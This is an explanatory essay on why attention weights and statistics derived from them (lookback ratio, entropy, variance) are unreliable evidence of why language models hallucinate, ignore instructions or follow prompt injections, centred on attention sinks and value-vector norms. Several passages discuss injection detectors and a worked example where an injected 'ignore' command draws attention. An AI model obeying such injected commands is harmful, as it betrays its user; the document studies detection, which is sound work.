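# Why raw attention weights mislead claims about how language models fail

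## How an attention head works and what people infer from its weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, in which small components called attention heads carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. When a head updates one piece of text, it gives each piece available to it a share of its attention, called an attention weight, between 0 and 1. Anyone with access to a model's internals can record these weights, and researchers often use them to explain or detect failures, such as a summary with facts that aren't in the article (hallucination), an assistant that obeys a command hidden in a web page (prompt injection), or an answer that ignores what the user asked for. They usually infer influence from weight, concluding, for example, that an instruction had little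 effect because it received little attention. This inference is unreliable because the weight is only one of the factors that determine what a head passes on.

### From tokens to weights

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as repeated addition, in which every layer adds to each token's running representation, called the residual stream. A layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so only the heads move information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into a probability for every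 possible next token.

Let xᵢ be the residual stream of token i as it enters the layer (after a rescaling step that does not matter here). A single attention head works as follows.

1. It multiplies xᵢ by a matrix WQ to get a query vector qᵢ. It also multiplies the vector xⱼ of each token up to and including token i by a second matrix WK, to get a key vector kⱼ. Training sets the entries of both matrices.
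2. It compares the query with each key: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Tokens after position i get no score, since the model may not look ahead.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where the sum runs over all tokens up to i. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
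4. A third matrix, WV, produces a value vector for each token, vⱼ = xⱼWV. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results and projects the sum through a fourth matrix: head output = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ)WO.
5. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream of token i.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that a token matched the query better than the other tokens did, though the match may still have been poor.

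The value vectors do not appear until step 4. Ferrando and colleagues treat the head as two separate circuits, one for choosing positions and one for what the head writes. They warn that analyzing the weights alone overlooks the size of the vectors the weights multiply.

### Why the weights look like an explanation

Attention weights are easy to plot as a heatmap, with one row for each token that the head updates, one column for each token it can draw on, and darker cells for larger weights. The model computes these weights in any ordinary run, and they are already on a common scale.

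Attention weights also look like a record of what the model read. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say this made them appealing because older recurrent networks stored context in opaque internal states, whereas attention gives an explicit map from token to token. Early studies found heads that linked a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake") or a pronoun to the person it referred to. Kadem and Zheng add that researchers rarely stated their assumption that a token with a large weight must matter to the outcome. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, describes attention heatmaps as a standard way to explain models that is still widely used for debugging, despite a dispute over its causal validity that began in 2019.

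The word "attention" probably makes it easier to say that a model lost focus or was unaware of a rule, because it referred to a mental act long before it named a weighted average.

### The statistics in use

A heatmap shows only one head, and a small model such as Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Safety researchers therefore reduce the weights to summary numbers.

The simplest measure is the mean weight on a span of text. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) averages the weights on the tokens that state a constraint ("write at least 400 words") over all heads and layers, and tracks this mean as the model writes its answer. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting prompt injection, instead sums the weights from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction, then averages the sums over a chosen set of heads. Unlike a mean, a sum tends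 to grow with the number of tokens, so the choice matters when spans differ in length. Other work gives each span's share of the attention. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports that at layer 31, 47.5% of an instruction-tuned model's span attention went to a distractor instruction and 14.5% to the target instruction.

A ratio compares two spans. The best-known example is the lookback ratio, which Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, devised to detect summaries and answers that depart from a source text. For each head they compute

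lookback ratio = mean weight on the context / (mean weight on the context + mean weight on newly generated tokens).

Because the formula uses means, the ratio can be low even when most of a head's weight goes to the article. If a 400-token article receives 80% of the weight and 20 generated tokens receive the rest, the mean weights per token are 0.002 and 0.01, and the ratio is only 0.17. Chuang and colleagues feed the ratios from all heads to a simple classifier, which learns which ones go with hallucination, rather than interpreting each ratio separately.

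Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weights: H = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ. It is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens, when all have equal weight. The three weights in the example above have an entropy of 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) uses the common reading that low entropy means sharp focus and high entropy means dispersed attention. The paper averages entropy over the heads in each layer, then treats the standard deviation across layers as a sign that the model's reasoning has become unstable.

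Whether an attention entropy value is high or low depends heavily on the model and the layer. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured a steady fall in entropy in OPT-1.3B, from 3.91 at the first layer to 0.79 near the last. In a small Llama model, entropy fell, rose and fell again. Such differences exist even when nothing has gone wrong, so a raw entropy value means little without a baseline from the same layer of the same model.

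Variance in attention can be used to find an outlier among several pieces of text. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) study systems that fetch passages from a database before answering, where an attacker may have planted one of the passages. For each passage, they sum the attention from the answer to the passage's most-attended tokens, then normalize the sums across passages. A passage that receives far more than its share of attention raises the variance, and their filter removes that passage.

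The last statistic instead measures how much attention a token receives. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the weights that a token gets from itself and from every later position. Early tokens share attention with few others, so they automatically receive large weights. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, correct for this by multiplying each weight by the number of tokens that shared the total. A head that spread its attention evenly would then score 1 for every token, and departures from 1 can be compared across the text.

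Each of these formulas takes the attention weights as its only input. None contains a value vector.

### Prediction and cause

Suppose a user asks for an answer without commas, and the model uses commas anyway. Someone who has recorded the attention weights might make either of two claims:

- *Predictive:* answers that break the rule tend to come with less attention on the words "no commas" than answers that keep it.
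- *Causal:* the model broke the rule because those words received too little attention, and with more attention on them it would have kept it.

To show that an attention statistic predicts failure, researchers need labelled examples and a score. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictive claim need not explain why the statistic works, but it should specify the kinds of data it works on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a typical case, in which the entropy of first-layer attention detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC of up to 0.941 on questions that came with a supporting passage. The result did not carry over to datasets without one.

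A causal claim needs an experiment that changes the attention, or the head, and then measures the behaviour. Authors often move from the first claim to the second without such an experiment. Li and colleagues had found that asking models to reason step by step made them worse at following simple instructions: 13 of 14 models lost accuracy on one benchmark, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. To find out why, they compared attention to the constraint tokens with and without reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop in attention was on average larger where reasoning had hurt the answer than where it had helped. They conclude that lower attention is "predictive of reasoning-induced failures", which is what they measured. A few lines later the diminished "awareness" of the constraints "increases the risk of violating instructions", and that is a claim about causes. (Their introduction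 is more careful, and says only that the shift might explain part of the effect.)

Much of the drop could have another explanation. Weights sum to 1, and the reasoning text adds hundreds of tokens that each take a share, so attention to the original constraint can fall whether or not the model goes on to obey it. The model may also restate the constraint while reasoning and later draw on that restatement. Li and colleagues tested four remedies, and some worked, but each changed the prompt, the number of passes or the decision whether to reason. None directly changed the attention weights, so the remedies' success is not evidence about the weights.

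Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, makes a stronger claim from less evidence. Models in this study could repeat earlier instructions almost perfectly but still failed to act on them. To explain the "root causes", Han shows attention heatmaps of two failures by Llama-3.2-Instruct. In one, an instruction to keep private information secret receives little attention, and the latest request receives most of it. Han shows no heatmap of a success for comparison. If the secrecy instruction also receives little attention when the model keeps the secret, the pattern does not even predict the failure. Hung and colleagues make a much larger comparison, in which stronger injection attacks coincide with less attention to the original instruction. They too present this shift as the reason models follow the injected command, but their detector would work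 equally well if something earlier in the network caused both the shift and the obedience.

Other authors limit their claims to prediction. Choudhary and colleagues state that they use attention as a proxy that takes little compute, and do not claim that it measures a passage's causal influence. More and Pawar leave the causes of their signal to future work.

Tests of the causal claim have had mixed results. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) describes a method that raises the share of attention an instruction receives if it falls below a target while the model writes. Models followed instructions better with this method. Dangal and Shakya hypothesized that short grammatical words help carry context forward, but raising attention to those words by 16–24% in small models mostly brought no benefit. Even when extra attention helps a model, the original failure might have had another cause.

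### Faithful explanations, and why weights may not be

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. In practice, we test whether it predicts the effect of interventions. Removing what was identified as important should change the behaviour, and removing the rest should not. Kadem and Zheng contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is agreement with human intuition. A heatmap in which a film-review classifier attends to "dreadful" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on that word.

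Attention sinks are the clearest reason to doubt what people infer from attention weights. A sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention from many positions regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Gu and colleagues measured the value vectors that these weights multiply in Llama-3-8B and found that the first token's are much shorter than the average for other tokens.

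In a hypothetical example, the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05, while a word in the user's instruction has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2. Before the final projection, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.045 and the instruction word contributes one of length 0.1. The first token looks eighteen times as important on the heatmap, even though the vector it adds to the sum is less than half as long.

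Statistics computed from attention weights have the same problem. The lookback ratio counts the first token as part of the context, so a head that puts most of its weight there counts as looking back at the source. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the first of 100 tokens and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.43 nats, out of a possible 4.61. Such low entropy is usually read as sharp focus, but if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head may have added almost nothing to the residual stream.

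## What the arithmetic of attention shows

The triangle inequality sets an upper limit on how much a head can add to the residual stream. A sum of vectors is never longer than their separate lengths added together, and a head output is a sum of value vectors, each scaled by an attention weight. Write uⱼ for the value vector of token j after the projection WO, and ‖uⱼ‖ for its length. Then

‖head output at token i‖ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ‖uⱼ‖.

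*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) calls uⱼ a projected value vector. Projecting each vector before adding gives the same output as projecting the sum, but lengths should be measured after projection because WO can stretch some vectors and shrink others. Each term on the right of the inequality is a token's weighted value norm, which limits how much that token can add. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the inequality to explain why attending to tokens with short value vectors is close to doing nothing. The head's weights still sum to 1, but the residual stream barely changes.

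### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a web page that contains an injected command, and an attention head is updating the last token of the prompt. In this simplified example, the head can draw on only four tokens: a marker that opens the text, "summarize" from the user's request, "ignore" from the injected command, and "the".

| Token | Attention weight | Length of projected value vector | Weighted value norm | Share of the total |
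|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 16% |
| "summarize" | 0.06 | 5 | 0.30 | 55% |
| "ignore" | 0.03 | 4 | 0.12 | 22% |
| "the" | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 7% |

The weighted norms add up to 0.55, so the head output cannot be longer than that. "Summarize" accounts for over half of that total with 6% of the weight. If the marker's vector had length 5 instead of 0.1, the limit would rise from 0.55 to 4.96 without changing the heatmap.

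The inequality gives only an upper limit on the length of the output, which may be shorter because the vectors can partly cancel. It also covers only what the head adds to the residual stream. Later layers might respond strongly to a short vector that points in a particular direction, so a weighted norm of 0.09 makes a large effect on the answer less likely but does not rule it out.

### What a nearly silent head implies

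The triangle inequality starts with a short value vector and concludes that the token adds little. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a converse. If a head attends almost wholly to one token and outputs almost nothing, that token's value vector must be short:

‖uₛ‖ ≤ (δ + ε·Vmax) / (1 − ε).

The terms are as follows.

- uₛ is the value vector of the sink, measured in the same space as the head output.
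- ε is the most weight that the head gives to all other tokens combined, at any of the positions under study. The sink therefore has a weight of at least 1 − ε at each of them.
- δ is the greatest length of the head output at those positions.
- Vmax is the length of the longest value vector in the text.

The proof splits the output into the sink's part and a remainder from all other tokens. The remainder has a total weight of at most ε, so its length is at most ε·Vmax. The output has length at most δ, so the sink's part has length at most δ + ε·Vmax. That part is uₛ multiplied by a weight of at least 1 − ε, so dividing by 1 − ε gives the bound.

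If the sink has 99% of the weight, the output is no longer than 0.05 and the longest value vector has length 5, then the sink's vector can have a length of at most 0.10, or 2% of the longest. The bound loosens quickly as the sink's weight falls. In the four-token example, where ε is 0.10 and the output could be as long as 0.55, the bound on the marker's length is 1.17, far more than its actual length of 0.1. Once half the weight lies elsewhere, the bound is at least Vmax and excludes nothing, because the other tokens have enough weight to cancel a sink vector of any length found in the text. The result therefore applies to heads with extreme sinks, and using it requires measuring the head output as well as the weights.

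*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves a related result that derives a minimum attention weight from a small output. Suppose one token has a value vector no longer than c₀, while every other value vector extends at least c₁ along some shared direction, which prevents them from cancelling one another. If the output is shorter than δ, the token with the short value vector must have a weight of at least (c₁ − δ)/(c₀ + c₁). With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 4 and δ = 0.5, this minimum is about 0.85. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so under these assumptions a head can produce a small output only by putting most of its weight on the token with the short value vector.

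### A sink that changes every position

A sink may also have a value vector of ordinary length. In that case, every position that attends to it receives nearly the same vector. Fesser and colleagues put this in terms of the matrix O, which has one row for the head output at each position. If one sink has a weight close to 1 in every row, then

O ≈ aₛuₛᵀ,

where aₛ lists the weights that the positions give to the sink. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that every row is a multiple of the same vector. The error in any row is at most ε·Vmax. If the sink's weight is at least 0.95 everywhere and its vector has length 5, also the greatest length in the text, each position receives between 4.75 and 5 units of one shared vector and at most 0.25 from everything else.

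This is a broadcast sink, and here a large weight does come with a large addition to the residual stream. But a reader of the heatmap may still misinterpret it. Adding the same vector to every token does not change the differences between tokens. In a language model that reads from left to right, the first token cannot draw on later tokens, so its value vector does not depend on the rest of the prompt. If the opening marker is a broadcast sink, it therefore supplies a constant vector, and only the amount that each position takes can depend on the prompt.

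Fesser and colleagues trained very small models on sequences of 32 random vectors to see whether both kinds of sink would form. One task required a head to leave some tokens unchanged while updating others. For the tokens it had to leave unchanged, the trained head gave 99.3% of its attention to a sink whose projected value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting the sink's vector to zero left the model's error at 0.019. When they kept the weights but replaced the sink's vector with an ordinary token's, the error rose to 0.50.

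The other task required the model to find one token in the sequence and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. In the model's second layer, that token received 96.7% of the attention. Setting its value vector to zero raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07, while doing the same to an ordinary token barely changed it. Weights of 99.3% and 96.7% would be hard to tell apart on a heatmap, but zeroing the heavily attended token's value vector made no difference in one model and greatly increased the error in the other. Fesser and colleagues designed the tasks to call for these behaviours, so the results show that training can produce both, but not which is typical of language models.

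### Variance and the largest weight

Variance is meant to capture how unevenly a head divides its attention. It equals the mean of the squared weights minus the square of the mean weight. Since n weights that sum to 1 have a mean of 1/n,

variance = (Σⱼ aⱼ²)/n − 1/n².

Squaring increases the largest weight's share of the total. In the four-token example, the squares are 0.81, 0.0036, 0.0009 and 0.0001. They add up to 0.8146, and the marker accounts for 99.4% of that sum. The variance is 0.8146/4 − 1/16 = 0.141.

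Removing the marker and rescaling the other weights so that they again sum to 1 gives "summarize", "ignore" and "the" weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.46, so the variance is 0.46/3 − 1/9 = 0.042. This smaller number measures how the head divides its attention among the words, which is usually what a researcher wants to know.

The original variance contains almost no trace of it. Let s be the sink's weight and bⱼ the rescaled weight of each other token. Then

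Σⱼ aⱼ² = s² + (1 − s)² Σⱼ bⱼ².

When s is 0.9, the factor (1 − s)² is 0.01, so the pattern among the other tokens barely affects the variance. If the head divided its remaining 10% equally among the three words, the variance would be 0.1408. If it gave the whole 10% to "ignore", the variance would be 0.1425. Any other split gives a variance between those two values. If the marker's weight falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the words keep their proportions, the variance drops to 0.102, a change more than twenty times as large as that range.

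A detector can avoid this by computing variance only over units of text that exclude the sink. Choudhary and colleagues' filter for planted passages compares only the passages with one another, so the calculation excludes an opening marker outside them, though it would still include a sink inside a passage.

### What this implies for entropy

Entropy has the same problem in a milder form, because it does not square the weights. With H(s) for the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else,

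entropy = H(s) + (1 − s) × (entropy of the rescaled weights).

The four-token row has an entropy of 0.41, or 30% of the maximum for four tokens. Without the marker, the entropy is 0.90, or 82% of the maximum for three. Both calculations are correct, but the head looks focused when the marker is included and scattered when it is left out.

*Page-EntroKV* (Inbasekaran, 2026) shows that changing the entropy formula does not help distinguish heads that retrieve a specific word from heads that attend to a sink. The paper needs this distinction because it proposes to save memory by discarding less important tokens without losing a word that only one specialized head retrieves. It uses collision entropy, the negative logarithm of the sum of squared weights. This is about 0.10 both for a head with 95% of its weight on an opening marker and for a head with 95% on a word deep in a long text. Inbasekaran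 proves that all Rényi entropies, including ordinary entropy, fail in the same way, because each depends on the size of the largest weight and not on which token has it.

Inbasekaran corrects for this by dropping the first four tokens and rescaling the remaining weights before computing anything. If the sink head spreads the remaining 5% of its attention evenly over 1,000 other tokens, its collision entropy becomes 6.9, the highest possible value, while the retrieval head's stays near 0.10.

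Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights can make an almost idle head look like a perfect retriever. Suppose a head gives 99.9% of its weight to a marker with a value vector near zero and the last 0.1% to one word. After rescaling, the word has a weight of 1. Researchers who remove a sink should therefore report its weight alongside the rescaled figure. Dropping a fixed set of opening tokens also misses sinks elsewhere. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, note that punctuation can also attract large weights but often carries information gathered from earlier text, so discarding all such tokens would be a mistake. They suggest looking for tokens that combine a high weight with a short value vector.

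### Longer prompts

Both statistics also change with prompt length, even when the largest attention weight stays the same. The table below holds that weight at 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over the remaining tokens.

| Tokens | Variance | Entropy | Entropy as a share of its maximum | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.23 |
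| 100 | 0.0080 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.00081 | 1.02 | 0.15 | 1.23 |

In a long prompt the variance is close to s²/n, so doubling the length halves it. Between 10 and 1,000 tokens it falls by a factor of 88. Someone who compared short successful prompts with long failed ones could report that attention was much more even in the failures, although the dominant weight was the same in both.

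Entropy rises over the same range, which also looks like dispersion. The usual correction for length is to divide entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of tokens. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, uses this correction to compare a dataset with 4 positions to one with 35, because their maximum entropies differ by a factor of 2.6. But in the table, the corrected entropy falls toward 0.10, the share of weight outside the dominant token, as the prompt grows, which would suggest that the head is becoming more focused.

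The last column, which gives 1/Σⱼ aⱼ², is steadier and hardly changes with length here. Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use this quantity as an effective sample size in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*. It ranges from 1, when one token has all the weight, to n, when all tokens share it equally. But it is as insensitive as variance to changes among the smaller weights.

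Other corrections for length can leave the sink in place. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies attention entropy in the training of reasoning models, tests two variants besides the logarithmic one. One keeps only the largest weights, the other keeps only the first 256 positions, and both rescale what is left. Both therefore keep an opening token with a dominant weight. The paper also averages the weights of all heads in a layer before it computes entropy, which can change the result. If one head attends only to "summarize" and another only to "ignore", each has an entropy of zero, but their averaged weights have an entropy of 0.69. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* warns against averaging weights over samples before computing entropy, because this can only raise the result.

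Holding the dominant weight at 0.90 is an assumption. If the favoured token's score exceeds all the others, which are equal, by 6.8, its weight is 0.90 with 100 tokens. With 10,000 tokens and the same gap, its weight is 0.08, because the many small terms in the softmax denominator add up. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if scores stay within a fixed range, every weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026) gives a gap that is enough to prevent this, which grows with the logarithm of n. A head can keep a dominant weight in a long prompt, but only if its scores spread further apart. Variance falls with length whether or not they do.

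### Why attention to an instruction can fall when a sink rises

Because the weights sum to 1, no weight can change alone. If the sink has weight s and token j has a share bⱼ of the rest, token j's weight is (1 − s)bⱼ. That weight may fall because the share shrinks or because the sink's weight grows. The table shows two ways the weight on "summarize" could drop by half.

| Case | Marker | "summarize" | "ignore" | "the" | Share of "summarize" outside the marker |
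|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 60% |
| Marker rises | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 60% |
| "ignore" rises | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 30% |

A researcher who recorded only the attention to the user's instruction would see the same fall in both cases. When the score for "ignore" rises, weight moves from the instruction to the injected command, which fits the usual account of prompt injection. When the marker's score rises, the injected command also loses half its weight, and nothing in the row suggests that it displaced the instruction. An increase of about 0.75 in the marker's score is enough to produce this change, with every other score unchanged. The detector by Hung and colleagues sums the attention to the instruction, so a low value could come from either case.

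A fall caused by the sink can still matter. Fu and colleagues write the head output as

head output ≈ (1 − s) Σⱼ bⱼuⱼ,

where the sum leaves out the sink, whose value vector they take to be near zero. (For a broadcast sink, the term s·uₛ has to go back in.) The factor 1 − s works like a volume control on everything else the head passes on. In the example, the three words could supply a vector of length up to 4.6 if they had all the weight. With the marker at 0.90 the limit is 0.46, and with the marker at 0.95 it is 0.23. The instruction's contribution has halved, but so has that of every other word, and a researcher should describe this as a quieter head rather than a distracted one.

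Comparing the weights of two spans removes the ambiguity. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the scores of those two tokens, so the ratio of "summarize" to "ignore" stays at 2 to 1 when the marker's score rises and becomes 1 to 2 when the score of "ignore" rises. The comparison works only if neither span contains a sink, and it doesn't measure how much the head adds in total.

Some newer models relax the constraint, which changes what their weights mean. As Fu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator that has no value vector, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than 1. This does not always remove the ordinary sink. In DeepSeek-V4, which has a similar term, the first token can still receive a large share of the weight. Qwen3-Next keeps weights that sum to 1 but multiplies each head's result by a separate gate between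 0 and 1. A head in such a model could give an instruction a weight of 0.9 while its gate was 0.01. The instruction's vector would then reach the residual stream at less than 1% of its length, and the attention weights would not show this reduction.

### What depends on the trained model

The inequalities hold for any head, but they take the lengths of the value vectors as given. They don't show how often large weights in trained language models fall on short vectors, or whether the sink's share tends to differ between failed and successful answers. Fesser and colleagues found both no-op and broadcast sinks in pretrained vision transformers, but those models process images and let every position attend to every other, so the proportions of the two kinds may be different in language models.

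## Measurements and ablations of sinks and no-op heads

Researchers first noticed attention sinks in BERT, a transformer from 2018 that reads text in both directions. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that over half of the attention in several middle layers went to the separator, a token that only marks where a sentence or passage ends. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply to the text. A gradient test supported this, since small changes to those attention weights barely affected the output.

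Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They studied models that generate text, in which the first token usually receives the most attention. Storing only the keys and values of recent tokens saves memory in a long conversation, but the models they tested broke down once the first tokens were no longer stored. The models worked again when a few of those tokens were kept. Without the sink, softmax has to give the sink's weight to other tokens with longer value vectors, so heads that had added little to the residual stream start adding more. The breakdown therefore does not imply that the first tokens held important information.

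Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, showed that a head can be dormant, or a no-op, on one kind of text and active on another. Head 26 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends mainly to a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. When they zeroed a head's output on text where it was dormant, the model predicted the text as well as before.

### Why sinks form

Most accounts of sinks begin with the softmax constraint, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to it. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that this constraint makes a sink unavoidable in at least one task, where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. For a one-layer model's error to approach zero, its attention to the first token must approach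 1 at every non-trigger position. In a deeper model, at least one layer must have a sink at some such position. One-layer softmax models trained on the task developed the predicted sinks. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solved it equally well without them.

The theorem applies to heads that must sometimes do nothing, but it does not establish how many heads in a language model must do so. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suggest why doing nothing might be widely useful. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations could become too similar, a problem they call over-mixing. A head that attends to a sink mixes less. In their experiments, context length, the number of layers and the way training texts are packed together all influenced sinks.

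A sink must also receive a high score from almost every query. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is unusually short, which on its own would lower its scores. But the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, and this alignment outweighs its shortness. They compare the key to a bias, a constant that raises the first token's score whatever the query.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced how one small model creates an attention sink at the first position. GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, the query bias, to every query in a head. It also adds a learned vector to each token that encodes the token's position in the text. The first feed-forward network turns the vector for the first position into one with a few extremely large entries. In later layers, the key matrices turn those entries into a key that points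 in the same direction as the query bias, so the first position gets a high score from every query.

Each step was tested by altering the model and measuring the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the text to the first position. The tests used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics and code.

| Change to GPT-2 | Mean weight on the first position | Share of the original |
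|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Give position 1 the positional vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Set every query bias to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 | 50% |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that match the largest entries | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100% |

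In GPT-2, erasing the first token's identity changed almost nothing, so the token's meaning cannot explain the attention weight it receives. Models that lack query biases, feed-forward networks or positional encodings also have sinks, so no part of this circuit is essential to sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form in different ways in different architectures, and that a remedy designed for one architecture may fail in another.

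Fu and colleagues trained their own models and tracked how sinks developed. They suggest that the first token's value vector shrinks, then spare attention moves to it, and finally some heads become mostly idle, although these changes can overlap. This order fits the softmax account, because a token can take spare weight without much effect on the head's output only once its value vector is short.

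### Zeroing heads in fourteen language models

If a head adds nothing useful on some input, zeroing its output there should do no harm. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and compared six scoring rules for choosing which heads to zero.

| What the rule measures | When it flags a head as inactive |
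|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of all value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the head's output at all tokens | Short |

Each rule also has a version that divides the score by the layer's average, which makes 12 rules in all. This adjusts for typical lengths, which vary greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value-vector length of 1 could be the highest of any head in the first layer and the lowest in the last. The study measures head outputs before the projection WO, but a check on three models using projected outputs gave similar results.

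Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the test on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, they scored every head and set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero within the same run. They tried several thresholds, up to one that flagged about 30% of heads, and recorded how many heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

With the best alternative rule for each model, an average of 12.18% of heads could be zeroed. The first-token rule, which earlier work had used to identify dormant heads, reached only 4.61%, fewer than two-fifths as many.

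The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because the 12.18% uses the best of 11 rules for each model, while the first-token result uses only one. However, one rule, which divides the average length of the head's output by the layer average, ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. The other benchmarks gave the same ordering: 21.38% against 10.01% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and 14.45% against 6.90% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

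The averages hide large differences between models. The first-token rule slightly outperformed the best alternative in three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, where it allowed 11.04% of heads to be removed, compared with 9.88%. In one OLMo-2 model, it allowed only 2.14% to be removed, compared with 20.60% for the best alternative. The position of the sinks probably explains much of this variation. OLMo-2 divides its sink attention between two tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, so a rule that examines only the first token will miss many idle heads.

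Prompt length also complicates the first-token rule. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the first-token threshold at 0.077 on MMLU but at 0.265 on PIQA. With a threshold of 0.077, a head can count as a sink head while giving over 90% of its attention to other tokens. The threshold for the adjusted output length was similar on both benchmarks, at 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA. The first-token rule flagged mostly heads in late layers on MMLU but many in early layers on PIQA, while the output rule flagged heads in similar layers on both.

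The rules also flag different heads. When each rule was set to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, every other rule except the layer-adjusted version of the first-token rule shared less than 19% of its picks with the first-token rule. This includes the entropy rule, which also uses only attention weights. Two researchers using different rules could therefore report the same share of inactive heads in one model while describing largely different heads.

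### What an MMLU score can show

MMLU is a useful minimal test of whether a head matters. If accuracy falls sharply when a set of heads is zeroed, the model needed those heads to answer the questions. Zeroing heads selected by the output rule preserved accuracy better than zeroing heads at random. This is strong evidence that heads with short outputs are often dispensable, at least when the model only has to choose among four answers in a single run.

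Accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. If zeroing some heads turns 350 right answers into wrong ones and 300 wrong answers into right ones, 650 answers have changed, but the number of right answers has fallen by only 50 out of 14,042 questions, or 0.36 percentage points.

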